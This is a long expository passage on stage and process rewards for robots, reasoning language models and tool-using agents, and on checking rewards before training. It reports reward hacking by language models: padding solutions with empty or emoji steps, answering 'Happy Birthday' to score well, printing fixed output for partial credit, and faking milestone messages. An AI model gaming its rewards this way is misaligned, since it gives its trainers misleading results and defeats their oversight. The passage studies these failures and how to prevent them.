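Researchers often grade progress models by how well their estimates put the frames of a video in chronological order. Tan and colleagues' model scored 0.953 on this kind of test, where 1 is a perfect match. The test suits smooth demonstrations, but not attempts where something goes wrong. Suppose a robot's true progress at six moments is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, because it dropped the object after the third. A model whose estimates match these values exactly scores only 0.71, while a model whose estimates rise steadily despite the drop scores 1.

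Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, built a benchmark that includes such setbacks. Its 3,156 recordings, almost 16 hours in all, show a physical robot turning and pushing parcels or scanning and storing medicine bottles. People marked the stages and the exact frames of each mistake, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. Only 263 recordings contain a mistake, and all of them end in success, so the benchmark tests recovery but not attempts that fail for good.

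During a marked mistake, the progress label falls, usually as fast as it had been rising. It then rises again, reaching its end-of-stage value when the stage ends. These labels are clearly better than steadily rising ones, but they still measure progress by time. The label falls less when the robot drops an object in half a second than when it fumbles for two seconds, even if the drop leaves more work to redo.

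Wang and colleagues also built a progress model that keeps a memory of earlier images and gives a probability for each of 201 levels of progress. If an image could belong to a point 20% or 80% of the way through the task, the average is 50%, which fits neither. The model instead picks the likely level closest to its previous estimate. On the bottle task, where 25 of 120 test recordings contained mistakes, this method had an average error of 3.3 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the median of the same probabilities. On the parcel task, where only one of 196 test recordings contained a mistake, the median did slightly better. Testing only on recordings without mistakes would therefore have made the median look like the better method, even though it handles mistakes less well.

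SARM, an earlier model that also uses stages, had an error of 3.5 points on the bottle task. Its estimates fluctuated more, although it ordered the frames somewhat better. Wang and colleagues didn't train a policy on any of these scores, so the benchmark measures how well each model tracks progress in a recording but doesn't establish which would make the best reward.

### Accurate on recordings, less reliable in training

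The few direct comparisons suggest that a reward model's accuracy on recordings only weakly predicts how useful it is for training. Fang and colleagues tested two sizes of RoboReward, a general model trained to grade robot videos on a five-point scale. The larger version was more accurate on recordings, with an average error of 0.230 compared with 0.275. They then used each model to steer a simulated arm towards an object. At every step, the arm tried 28 small movements from the same position and made the one whose resulting image scored highest. With the larger model, the arm stayed further from the object on two of three tasks and on average. Three tasks are a small sample, but choosing a good next movement is a different skill from grading a whole video.

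Xu and colleagues' Robo-Dopamine 2.0 results support the same conclusion. Their four kinds of progress model led to success rates from 72.2% to 86.8% in simulation, but the frame-order scores in their tests on recordings mostly fell between 0.96 and 0.99. Near the top of that scale, small differences in score can accompany large differences in training results.

The clearest evidence comes from *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which trained policies on learned rewards and used the simulator's own records to measure what the policies did. In the main task, a robot had to open the middle of several drawers. An attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot did not open the middle drawer and pulled the upper one further out instead. The initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and made this mistake in 14.1%. The table shows how further training changed these rates, in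 percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-object failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, larger version | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's own measure of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer with the other drawers put back | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Robometer is another general model, trained to estimate progress, predict success and compare attempts. In this experiment, it received eight frames of each attempt and returned the probability of success. The robot was learning to open the wrong drawer at least as fast as the right one, although training appeared to be working when judged by the success rate alone.

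Robometer had also passed the usual accuracy test. On attempts by the initial policy, it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But this figure combines two very different comparisons. In about 83% of the failures, the robot did something other than open the wrong drawer, usually without getting far, and Robometer ranked successes above these about 91% of the time. Against wrong-object failures it managed only 54%, barely better than a coin toss:

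0.83 × 0.91 + 0.17 × 0.54 ≈ 0.85

Most of the cases were easy, which made failures on the hard ones difficult to see. Robometer could identify the task as opening a drawer, but not which drawer the instruction specified. When the researchers changed the instruction to ask for the upper drawer, it still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one.

### Why both rates rise together

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a simple model of training in which a penalty keeps the new policy close to the initial one. In the ideal case, the probability of each kind of attempt is multiplied by

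e^(r/β)

and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here r is the reward, and a smaller β means stronger training. If training is gentle, an outcome becomes more common whenever its average reward is above the average of all attempts. It doesn't have to score higher than success.

On the drawer task, successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-object failures 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32. The remaining failures must therefore have averaged about 0.18. Suppose for simplicity that every attempt receives its group's average score, and that β = 0.5. Successes then rise from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong-object failures from 14% to 23%, while the other failures shrink from 69% to 47%. Both kinds of drawer opening grow at the expense of attempts that got nowhere, much as they did in the experiment. (Real training can also create new behaviour, so the formula is only an approximation.)

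As training gets stronger, the attempts with the highest scores matter most. If those attempts are failures involving the wrong object, they eventually replace successes too. This happened in two training runs with a more restricted policy, where the success rate fell.

The researchers tested the explanation by predicting, before training, what a robot would learn on another task. It had to stack a bright red cube on a block while a second cube stood nearby. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the wrong cube mainly replaced stacking the right one, and the researchers had to compare the scores for those two outcomes directly. In one of three arrangements, the scores favoured the wrong cube, so they predicted that training would make the mistake more common. It rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. They predicted no increase in the other two arrangements, and the mistake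 disappeared in both.

Such a prediction needs only 120 to 512 attempts by the initial policy, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It was correct in all nine main studies, and the researchers had made it before training in seven of them. In related experiments on the drawer task, the gap between the average score of wrong-object failures and that of all attempts had a correlation of 0.80 with the change that followed. The correlation was only 0.10 for how well Robometer separated successes from wrong-object failures. So even a more targeted accuracy test on recorded attempts would have been little help in predicting the effect of training.

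Luo and colleagues also found a fix for training in simulation, and the last row of the drawer table shows its results. After each attempt, a program returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, rerenders the images and has Robometer score them. A robot that wrongly opened the upper drawer then appears to have opened nothing. A simpler fix, giving no reward whenever another object moved, failed on the drawer task because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

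The problem also appeared on a physical robot. In 120 trials each, the initial policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time, and the policies trained on Robometer's original scores did so 24.2% of the time. With the repaired reward, the rate was 10.8%, and the policies succeeded about as often as with the original scores.

### Checking steps instead of estimating progress

RoboStep uses the vision-language model to judge whether the current step is complete, rather than to estimate progress through the whole task. One model divides the task into steps and writes a reward for each. During training, only the current step's reward is active. A second model examines images from the start of the attempt and the present moment, and sometimes a few in between. If it judges the step complete, the agent receives a one-time bonus and the next step's reward becomes active. The policy also receives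 the current step as an input.

Zhang and colleagues compared this with five progress models on 75 simulated tasks.

| Reward | Average success |
| --- | --- |
| The simulators' own rewards | 67.0% |
| RoboStep, with rules that check each step | 58.8% |
| RoboStep, with a vision-language model that checks each step | 49.0% |
| Five progress models, including Robometer and RoboReward | 4.4% to 11.8% |
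| Only for completing each step | 11.8% |
| Only for completing the task | 8.8% |

The gap between 49.0% and 11.8% doesn't come only from how the methods use the vision-language model. Within each step, RoboStep's rewards use positions and distances from the simulator, which the progress models have to infer from images. Rewards for completed steps alone did no better than the best progress model, so the guidance within steps probably accounts for much of the gap. A closer comparison would give both methods the same guidance or restrict both to images.

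Another experiment, on a subset of the tasks, tested the value of taking the steps in order. The researchers used rules to check the steps and compared the usual design, which rewards one step at a time, with a version that had no bonuses and kept the rewards for all steps active at once. When the policy's input included its current step, the success rate was 67.8% with one step at a time and 42.8% with all rewards active. Without that input, the rates were 46.9% and 40.2%. As in Camacho and colleagues' work with reward machines, the agent benefited most from stage rewards when its input also included the current stage.

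The vision-language model was a better checker than the rules for tasks with cloth and liquids, where a completed step is easier to recognise than to define. It led to 31.5% success with deformable objects, compared with 27.0% using the rules, and to 51.9% with liquids, compared with 39.5%.

A checker does much more harm by accepting unfinished steps than by rejecting completed ones. Zhang and colleagues added artificial errors to a perfect checker, with which policies had succeeded in 94.0% of attempts. Success fell to 66.0% when the checker wrongly rejected 30% of completed steps, and to 21.8% when it wrongly accepted unfinished steps 30% of the time. After a wrong rejection, the robot is still working on the right step and can be checked again, whereas a wrong acceptance gives the bonus and starts rewarding the next step too early. Mistaking the upper drawer for the middle one would be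 a wrong acceptance.

Frequent checks make wrong acceptances more likely. If each check has a 5% chance of accepting an unfinished step and the errors are independent, checking every 16 steps over 128 steps gives a 34% chance of at least one wrong acceptance, compared with 5% for a single check. On Meta-World, success rose from 12.7% to 31.4% when the researchers checked every 128 steps instead of every 16, though on ManiSkill an intermediate interval worked best.

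Keeping track of steps also helps when something undoes the robot's work. In four sets of tests, the researchers disturbed the scene partway through the task. Policies that continued without adjusting for the disturbance recovered in 1.5% of cases. When the vision-language model rechecked the scene and returned the policy to the right step, the recovery rate was 76.0%, even though the policies had not been trained to recover. On a physical robot, where the model tracked the current step from camera images, average success on four tasks was 25.0%, compared with 16.7% for policies without step information.

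## Rewards for intermediate steps in language models

A language model solving a mathematics problem has much the same difficulty as the brick-stacking arm. The model writes its solution step by step, and the task reward comes only at the end, when a program compares the final answer with the correct one. The model is the agent, the state is the problem plus everything written so far, and each new step of reasoning is an action. A wrong final answer doesn't show which of twenty steps was wrong, so researchers have tried rewarding the individual steps as well.

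### Scoring the steps of a solution

A process reward model is a trained network that scores the intermediate steps of a language model's work, usually by how likely each step is to be correct. Training one requires examples of good and bad steps. People can label the steps by hand, but it is cheaper to have a language model finish the solution several times from each step. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, generated eight endings per step and labelled the step correct if at least one reached the right answer. This test is generous because a model can sometimes recover from a mistake. If it recovers one time in ten, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the eight endings will reach the right answer, and the mistake will then be labelled correct.

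During training, the simplest approach is to add the scores to the task reward:

total reward = α × (sum of all step scores) + reward for a correct answer

The constant α sets the weight of the step scores. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, each step score was between 0 and 1, α was 1, and a correct answer earned a reward of 5.

### Why adding up the scores fails

These scores work like a per-step stage reward, except that a language model can write any number of steps, while the robot arm's attempts had a fixed length. Six extra steps that score 0.9 each add 5.4 to the total, which is more than the reward for solving the problem.

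Gao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, which initially solved 24.90% of the competition problems in the MATH test set. Training on correct answers alone raised this to 30.58%, but with the step scores added, accuracy fell to 11.16% after one pass through the training problems. The model had found the same kind of loophole as the soccer robot that kept touching the ball. It wrote more and more short steps that contributed nothing, and eventually steps of a single word or emoji. In one response to a question about the tenth term of a sequence, the steps "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers" scored 0.98 and 0.97, and the return came to 146.42. Even the step "nothing" scored 0.13, so 39 such steps would earn more reward than a correct answer.

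The researchers tried two repairs. The first caps the scores. It subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with 0:

reward for step k = the lower of (score of step k − η) and 0

With η = 0.8, a step that scores 0.9 receives a reward of 0, and a step that scores 0.2 receives −0.6. Extra steps can no longer increase the total reward, so the model can gain only by avoiding low-scoring steps.

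The second repair pays differences:

reward for step k = score of step k − score of step k + 1

The next-to-last step keeps its whole score, and the last step gets only the reward for a correct answer. Training credits each step with all the rewards from that point on. The later scores cancel, much as they do in potential-based shaping, and each step ends up with its own score plus the reward for the answer. (The subtraction runs the other way round, though, so the proof that the best policy stays the same doesn't carry over.)

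| Reward used in training | Accuracy on MATH |
| --- | --- |
| No further training | 24.90% |
| Correct answer only | 30.58% |
| Correct answer and summed step scores | 11.16% |
| Correct answer and capped scores | 30.30% |
| Correct answer and differences | 30.68% |
| Correct answer, with scores capped and then differenced | 31.44% |

The repairs prevented the damage but improved accuracy little beyond what rewarding only the final answer achieved. Across the six models Gao and colleagues trained, the combined repair changed accuracy on MATH by −0.42 to +0.86 percentage points compared with rewarding only the answer. The gains were a little larger, 0.4 to 1.8 points, when the models sampled their words at random instead of always choosing the most likely one. Two simpler remedies, a fixed penalty per step and dividing the scores by the number of steps, could still give a repetitive solution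 a higher reward than a correct one.

### Letting the worst step decide

A single wrong step can ruin a proof, so researchers who use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions often rank each solution by its lowest step score. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule in training. Every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one gets that step's score as its credit, and every later step gets 0.

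Suppose a solution has three steps, which score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6, and its final answer is wrong because of a mistake in the second step. The last column shows what happens to the first step's credit if the model adds ten empty steps to the end, each scoring 0.9.

| Rule | Credit for step 1 | Credit for step 2 | Credit for step 3 | Step 1 after padding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.7 | 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 | 0.6 | 10.7 |
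| Difference | (0.9 − 0.2) + 0.2 = 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

Only the sum rewards padding. The difference rule lets the first step keep its 0.9 even though a mistake followed, whereas the minimum rule also penalizes the first step, on the reasoning that it led the model to the mistake.

In practice, Cheng and colleagues approximate the minimum by giving low scores much more weight:

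new reward = score × e^(−score/T) / (the sum of e^(−score/T) over all steps)

With their setting of T = 0.1, the three steps in the example receive rewards of about 0.001, 0.196 and 0.011. Each step's credit is the sum of its own reward and those of all later steps, so the credits are 0.21, 0.21 and 0.01, close to the last row of the table. The rest of the training program can stay as it is.

One solution from their training runs had nine steps. The first three planned the work, and the other six carried it out with mistakes. Their process reward model gave negative scores to wrong steps. When credit was calculated as a sum, the three planning steps received 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and the other six received negative credits. Training on such credits teaches a model to plan without solving anything, which is a form of partial completion. When credit was calculated as a minimum, all nine steps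 received slightly negative credits, and the first wrong step received the lowest.

With summed scores, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks had dropped from 39.5 before training to about 30. The table gives the results for the minimum rule on the same model.

| Reward used in training | Average of five benchmarks | Average without AMC23 |
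| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer only | 48.3 | 45.3 |
| Step scores only, minimum rule | 49.3 | 45.4 |
| Both, with known answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 | 46.0 |

Nearly all of the combination's lead in the first column comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5 and the other two scored 60.0. On two other base models, the combination beat answers alone by 3.8 and 2.7 points, with the gains spread more evenly across benchmarks. There is better evidence that step scores speed up training, since training with them needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy.

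The minimum rule can also be exploited. An extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it, so very short solutions are the safest. After about 270 updates with step scores alone, the model began to answer problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model scored these replies highly because it processes a solution from the beginning, and its scores don't account for whether anything follows. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every run that used step scores alone, and they prevented it by checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems.

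### The case for rewarding only the answer

The Chinese company DeepSeek avoided process reward models when it trained its reasoning models. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the first of these models, R1-Zero, received one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. During training, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches, although neither reward depended on length or on these behaviors.

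DeepSeek tried process rewards early on and gave three reasons for abandoning them. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, checking whether a step is correct is hard, since automatic labels may be poor and people can't label enough steps. Third, a language model in training learns to exploit any trained scorer, and retraining the scorer takes computing power and complicates the process. The company still found process reward models useful for ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, and it cautioned that its failure doesn't prove that the approach can't work.

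The experiments with the minimum rule support the third reason, since even a rule designed to prevent exploitation only delayed it. But rewarding only the answer also has limits. DeepSeek first tried it with smaller models, which did not improve meaningfully on AIME. The company attributes this to the models' capacity. It also fits the pattern in robotics, where a sparse reward is of little use to an agent that rarely succeeds.

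### Paying for a better chance of success

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that process rewards had disappointed because they measured the wrong thing. A correct step may be useless, such as a restatement of the question, while a clumsy or even incorrect one may help a model find the answer. They therefore reward the change in the chance of success:

reward for a step = chance of a correct answer after the step − chance before it

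The researchers estimate these chances using a second model, the prover. They have it finish the solution many times from each point, then train a network to predict the results. If the prover were the model in training, the extra reward would add nothing, because the training algorithm already compares the expected result after each action with the expected result before it.

The prover also needs the right level of skill. Suppose a good step raises the model's own chance of success from 10% to 30%. For a prover that makes four attempts and keeps the best, the chance would rise from 34% to 76%, so the reward for the step is 0.42. For a prover that makes 32 attempts, it would rise from 97% to almost 100%, so the reward is only 0.03. A very weak prover fails both before and after the step, which also gives a reward near 0. In the training experiments, a 2-billion-parameter prover worked best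 for both the 2-billion-parameter and 9-billion-parameter models, even though the models in training soon overtook it.

Setlur and colleagues rewarded each step by how much it changed a prover model's chance of solving the problem. Compared with rewarding only the final answer, this method raised test accuracy by more than 7% and reached the same accuracy with about a sixth of the training data. When they instead rewarded each step by a strong prover's chance of success after it, models learned only to rephrase the question. A strong prover succeeds after almost any rephrasing, so every such step received a high reward. Rewarding the change in that chance gives these steps nothing, because rephrasing the question doesn't make the prover more likely to succeed.

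If these changes were summed over a whole solution, they would cancel, leaving only the correctness of the answer and a constant. The method prevents this by crediting each step with only its own change. A good step in a failed solution therefore still becomes more likely. The researchers consider this the main benefit because it helps the model explore. But the method loses the guarantee that potential-based shaping provides.

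As of late 2026, rewarding outcomes is still the dominant way to train reasoning (*ConsensusBench*, 2026). *ConsensusBench* criticizes this method for giving every word of a long solution the same reward, and proposes adding intermediate results that a program can check as reliably as the final answer. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that step-by-step feedback can still produce overly long reasoning unless something else limits its length.

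Much of the recent work on process reward models aims to reduce the cost of labels. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trains them from final answers alone, on the principle that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest step. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a small model judge each step and then the whole solution, and rewards the model only when its overall verdict is right. After training on 3,200 solutions, the model scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first mistake in a solution. Cheng and colleagues had reported a record score of 57.5 for the process reward model they trained in 2025. Such judges should be harder to fool, but in robotics a reward model's accuracy on recorded attempts predicted little about its effect in training.

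### Milestones for agents

Language models also work as agents that search the web, operate a phone or write and run programs over many turns. The stages of these tasks are often easier to check than steps of reasoning, because the environment changes visibly. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) uses events as milestones, such as picking up or heating an object in a simulated household, or moving to a page closer to the right product in a simulated shop. In *MileGPO*, Qian, Wu and colleagues (2026) infer milestones from what successful attempts have in common, and give less weight to those that predict success unreliably. In *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026), a vision-language model proposes the milestones. Phone-operating agents with 7 billion parameters trained this way outperformed baselines with 72 billion, though the method depends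 on the quality of the proposed milestones.

For agents that answer questions by searching, *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) separates whether any search result contained the answer from whether the agent answered correctly. An outcome reward gives the same reward to an agent that found the evidence and misread it as to one that never found it. It also fully rewards a correct answer that no search result supports. The check for evidence only looks for the text of the answer in the results, so it can count evidence as found when it wasn't. For example, the answer "May" will appear in many irrelevant passages.

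A designer also has to choose when to give intermediate rewards. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) distinguishes giving each reward in the turn that earned it from giving the total at the end. A total at the end still gives partial credit, but the agent has to work out which turns deserved it.

Rewards for intermediate milestones made a large difference in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), where agents built machine-learning systems to compete for medals. A 30-billion-parameter model won a medal in 27.3% of cases with milestone rewards, compared with 13.6% when it was rewarded only for the correct format and a gold-medal result. Models with 8 and 14 billion parameters both reached 22.7% with milestones, compared with 13.6% and 18.2% respectively without them. These percentages are all multiples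 of 1/22, so the largest gap is probably the difference between six competitions and three. The sparse reward was also very hard to earn because it required a gold medal, and rewarding any medal might have closed part of the gap.

Milestones for this kind of work need to be hard to fake. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025), an agent earns partial credit when its program completes steps such as loading the data, building a model and training it. The program prints a message at each step to show that it got that far. A separate, unchanging copy of the language model inserts the commands that print these messages, because the agent could otherwise collect the credit by printing them without doing the work.

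Partial credit brought much smaller gains in travel planning. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, trained agents to look up flights, hotels and restaurants and write an itinerary that met every requirement, such as a budget. One reward gave credit at the end for each requirement met, and another gave credit only for a fully successful plan. A third started with partial credit and later switched to credit only for full success. The table shows success rates on 1,000 test requests.

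| Model size | Before reinforcement learning | Partial credit | Success only | Partial credit, then success only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 6.9% | 33.1% | 33.8% | 34.9% |
| 3 billion | 12.2% | 47.0% | 46.6% | 49.9% |
| 7 billion | 19.7% | 62.8% | 60.9% | 57.0% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that outcome-only feedback is insufficient because it was not the best choice at any model size. But it trailed steady partial credit by at most 2 points, a gap that chance alone could produce with 1,000 requests. All the agents had first learned from successful examples, so they already succeeded often enough to learn from the final reward. Partial credit also lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on question-answering tasks outside travel from 41.9% to 36.7%, compared with 38.7% after training on success alone.

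### Partial credit for passing some of the tests

The share of tests a program passes seems a natural intermediate reward, since a program that passes eight of ten tests looks nearly finished. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared it with a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. Their models wrote 16 programs for each coding problem, and training made the programs with above-average rewards more likely, as methods such as GRPO and RLOO do. If none of the 16 passes every test, the all-or-nothing reward gives them all 0, and only the share of tests passed can still rank them.

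| Model and method | One try, all tests required | One try, share of tests | 16 tries, all tests required | 16 tries, share of tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

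The percentages are the share of test problems each model solved completely. In the first set-up, partial credit sped up early learning, but the advantage had almost disappeared by the end. With 16 tries per problem, the models trained on partial credit did worse every time.

This happens because passing more tests doesn't reliably mean a program is closer to being correct. In one problem, the task was to calculate, for each number in a grid, the product of all the others. A brute-force program passed 84% of the tests and ran out of time on the rest. Another program used a sound method with a small error and passed fewer tests. Partial credit favours the first program, although the second needs only a small correction. Brute force is an unsuitable way to pass most of the tests because it is too slow to pass the rest, just as a grip that lifts a brick is unsuitable if it prevents stacking.

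To find out how common this was, Li and colleagues had a language model sort the failed programs for 392 problems into near misses and wrong approaches. In 57.4% of the problems, partial credit made at least one wrong approach more likely and at least one near miss less likely. The researchers also tried giving harder tests more weight, and switching to the all-or-nothing reward a third of the way through training. Neither change worked better than using the all-or-nothing reward throughout.

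*RefineRL* (2026) proposes squaring the share of tests that a program passes before its first failure. A program that passes the first five of ten tests earns 0.25 instead of 0.5, which leaves more reward for the later tests. But squaring doesn't change how programs rank, so a brute-force program that passes more tests before failing than a nearly correct one still earns more.

Rewarding a program merely for running can do more obvious harm. *Agnostics* (2025) describes a model that learned to write programs in Lua. The model received a reward of 1 for passing all tests and, in one version, 0.2 for a program that ran without errors but gave a wrong answer. The partial reward rose faster than the full one during training, and the model often ignored the problem and wrote a program that printed fixed text such as "0". It solved fewer problems than a model trained without the partial reward.

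A short calculation shows when this pays. Printing "0" earns a certain 0.2. If a serious attempt passes all tests with probability p and crashes with probability c, it earns

p + 0.2 × (1 − p − c) = 0.2 + 0.8p − 0.2c

on average. Giving up is therefore better whenever a crash is more than four times as likely as success. On a problem that the model solves 2% of the time, a crash rate above 8% is enough.

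## Checking a stage reward before trusting it

A designer can find many faults in a stage reward before training by calculating what an attempt would earn, which doesn't require a trained agent. Other faults appear only in the training records, and some escape both checks.

### Comparing returns on paper

The first check starts with a short list of attempts: a full success, the best stall, the best loop and a risky try at the next stage. The designer calculates the return of each one and compares the ranking with the intended one. Suppose a designer writes this reward for the brick task, with attempts of 150 steps:

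- 2 each time the arm lifts the brick from the table
- 0.05 for each step that the brick is in the air
- −5 if the arm drops the brick
- 10 for stacking the brick, which ends the attempt

It looks sound. Stacking earns five times as much as lifting, and the penalty for drops seems to rule out loops. As in earlier examples, the brick is in the air from step 51, and a successful arm stacks it at step 101. A loop takes ten steps, with the brick in the air for five of them. An arm that tries to stack the brick and fails drops it out of reach. Without discounting, the returns are:

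| Attempt | Calculation | Return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifts the brick and stacks it | 2 + 50 × 0.05 + 10 | 14.5 |
| Lifts it and holds it | 2 + 100 × 0.05 | 7 |
| Lifts it and drops it, ten times | 10 × (2 + 5 × 0.05 − 5) | −27.5 |
| Lifts it and puts it down gently, ten times | 10 × (2 + 5 × 0.05) | 22.5 |
| Tries to stack it, with a 40% chance of success | 0.4 × 14.5 + 0.6 × (−0.5) | 5.5 |

The reward passes the most obvious check, since stacking earns twice as much as holding. But an arm that repeatedly picks the brick up and puts it down gently avoids the drop penalty and earns more than one that stacks. Four of these loops followed by a stack would earn 23.5, so even an arm that finishes the task earns more by looping first. Holding the brick also earns more on average than trying to stack it, unless the arm succeeds more than 50% of the time. Without the drop penalty, that threshold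 would be 25%, so the penalty meant to prevent looping also discourages stacking.

If the arm can earn the lifting reward only once, looping is no longer worthwhile and the drop penalty is unnecessary. If the designer also removes the holding reward, success earns 12, the risky try earns 6 on average, and holding and looping earn 2 each. Any chance of success then makes trying worthwhile. The designer should repeat the calculation with the discount factor used in training, although in this example γ = 0.99 lowers the original 50% threshold only to 46.5%.

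A program can make similar comparisons on recorded attempts. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) presents CARD, a system in which a language model writes and revises rewards for robot tasks. Before training with a revised reward, CARD checks whether the reward scores successful attempts above failed ones. It compares average reward per step because many tasks end at success, so failed attempts last longer.

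This adjustment can hide stalling. Suppose holding earns 0.25 per step, and stacking earns 10 and ends the attempt. With the same timing as above, a successful attempt earns 22.5 in 101 steps, or 0.22 per step, while an attempt that only holds earns 25 in 150 steps, or 0.17 per step. The reward passes CARD's test, but the agent maximises total reward, so it does better by holding.

### Eight checks from research on driving

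*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) presents eight sanity checks and applies them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in detail. Failing any of the first four checks in the table reveals a flaw in the reward, while failing any of the others is only a warning.

| Check | What a failure looks like | Result or example in driving |
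| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe shaping | The reward includes hints about how to act, with no guarantee that they are safe | 13 of 19 papers used shaping, and none of the eight examined in detail discussed a guarantee |
| Order of preference | The reward ranks two attempts differently from people | 7 of 9 rewards rank a crash above staying parked |
| Risk | The reward tolerates a different level of risk from people | None of 9 rewards requires safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
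| Loopholes | Agents learn bad behaviour that the reward encourages | A racing car always tried to stay in the middle of the track |
| Missing outcomes | The reward omits something that people care about | A reward for progress ignores passengers' comfort |
| Double counting | Two parts of the reward measure the same outcome | Penalties for collisions and for repairs both count damage to the car |
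| Trial and error | The designer adjusted the reward until the agent did well | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits details such as the discount factor or when attempts end | 9 of 10 papers |

The crash comparison is between a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and a car that never leaves its parking space. People would prefer the second, but most of the rewards favour the first. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* shows how easily this happens. If a car gets 1 for each of four steps of progress and −1 for crashing on the fifth, the rewards for partial progress outweigh the penalty for crashing, and it earns 3 while a parked car earns 0.

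The risk check generalises the 50% threshold from the brick example. It finds the success probability p at which the agent is indifferent between trying and not trying:

p = (return for not trying − return for failure) / (return for success − return for failure)

For the brick reward, this is (7 + 0.5) / (14.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. One of the two driving rewards that passed the crash comparison was for crossing an intersection, and gave 1 for success, −10 for a collision and −0.01 per step. Waiting out the 100-step limit gives a total of −1, so, ignoring the time that a crossing takes, p is (−1 + 10) / (1 + 10), or 82%. The reward therefore favours driving even if almost 18% of crossings end in a collision. Where the car's view was blocked, the limit was 300 steps, so waiting gives −3 and p falls to 64%. The reward then favours driving at up to about twice that collision rate, even though the car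 can see less.

Knox and colleagues converted these probabilities into kilometres per collision. Even the most cautious reward would approve of a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. (One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

The threshold is too low in these papers, which makes reckless driving worthwhile, and too high in the brick example, which makes the arm too cautious. The right level depends on how bad a failure would be in reality. One objection to a realistic collision penalty is that a beginner would learn not to drive at all. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

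### Tuning a reward until one algorithm succeeds

Most designers rely on trial and error. They train an agent, look at what it does, adjust the reward and repeat. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward this way.

In one study, 30 people with research experience or advanced training in reinforcement learning had an hour to solve a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as few of them hungry as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, so drinking is a stage on the way to eating. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

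The researchers then used value iteration to find the best policy under each submitted reward and compared its performance with that of the best policy for the actual task. Sixteen of the 30 rewards (53%) failed in at least one layout. Twenty-five worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when the two were in opposite corners.

One participant set the reward at 1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 when it was only hungry, −0.35 when it was only thirsty, and −1 when it was both. Under these rewards, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though their order seems sensible. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has a 61% chance of becoming thirsty before it arrives, and it then loses 1 at each step on the way back to the water. If it stays at the water, it earns 0.3 at most steps. In the study, 83% of participants chose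 rewards by judging how good each situation was on its own, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

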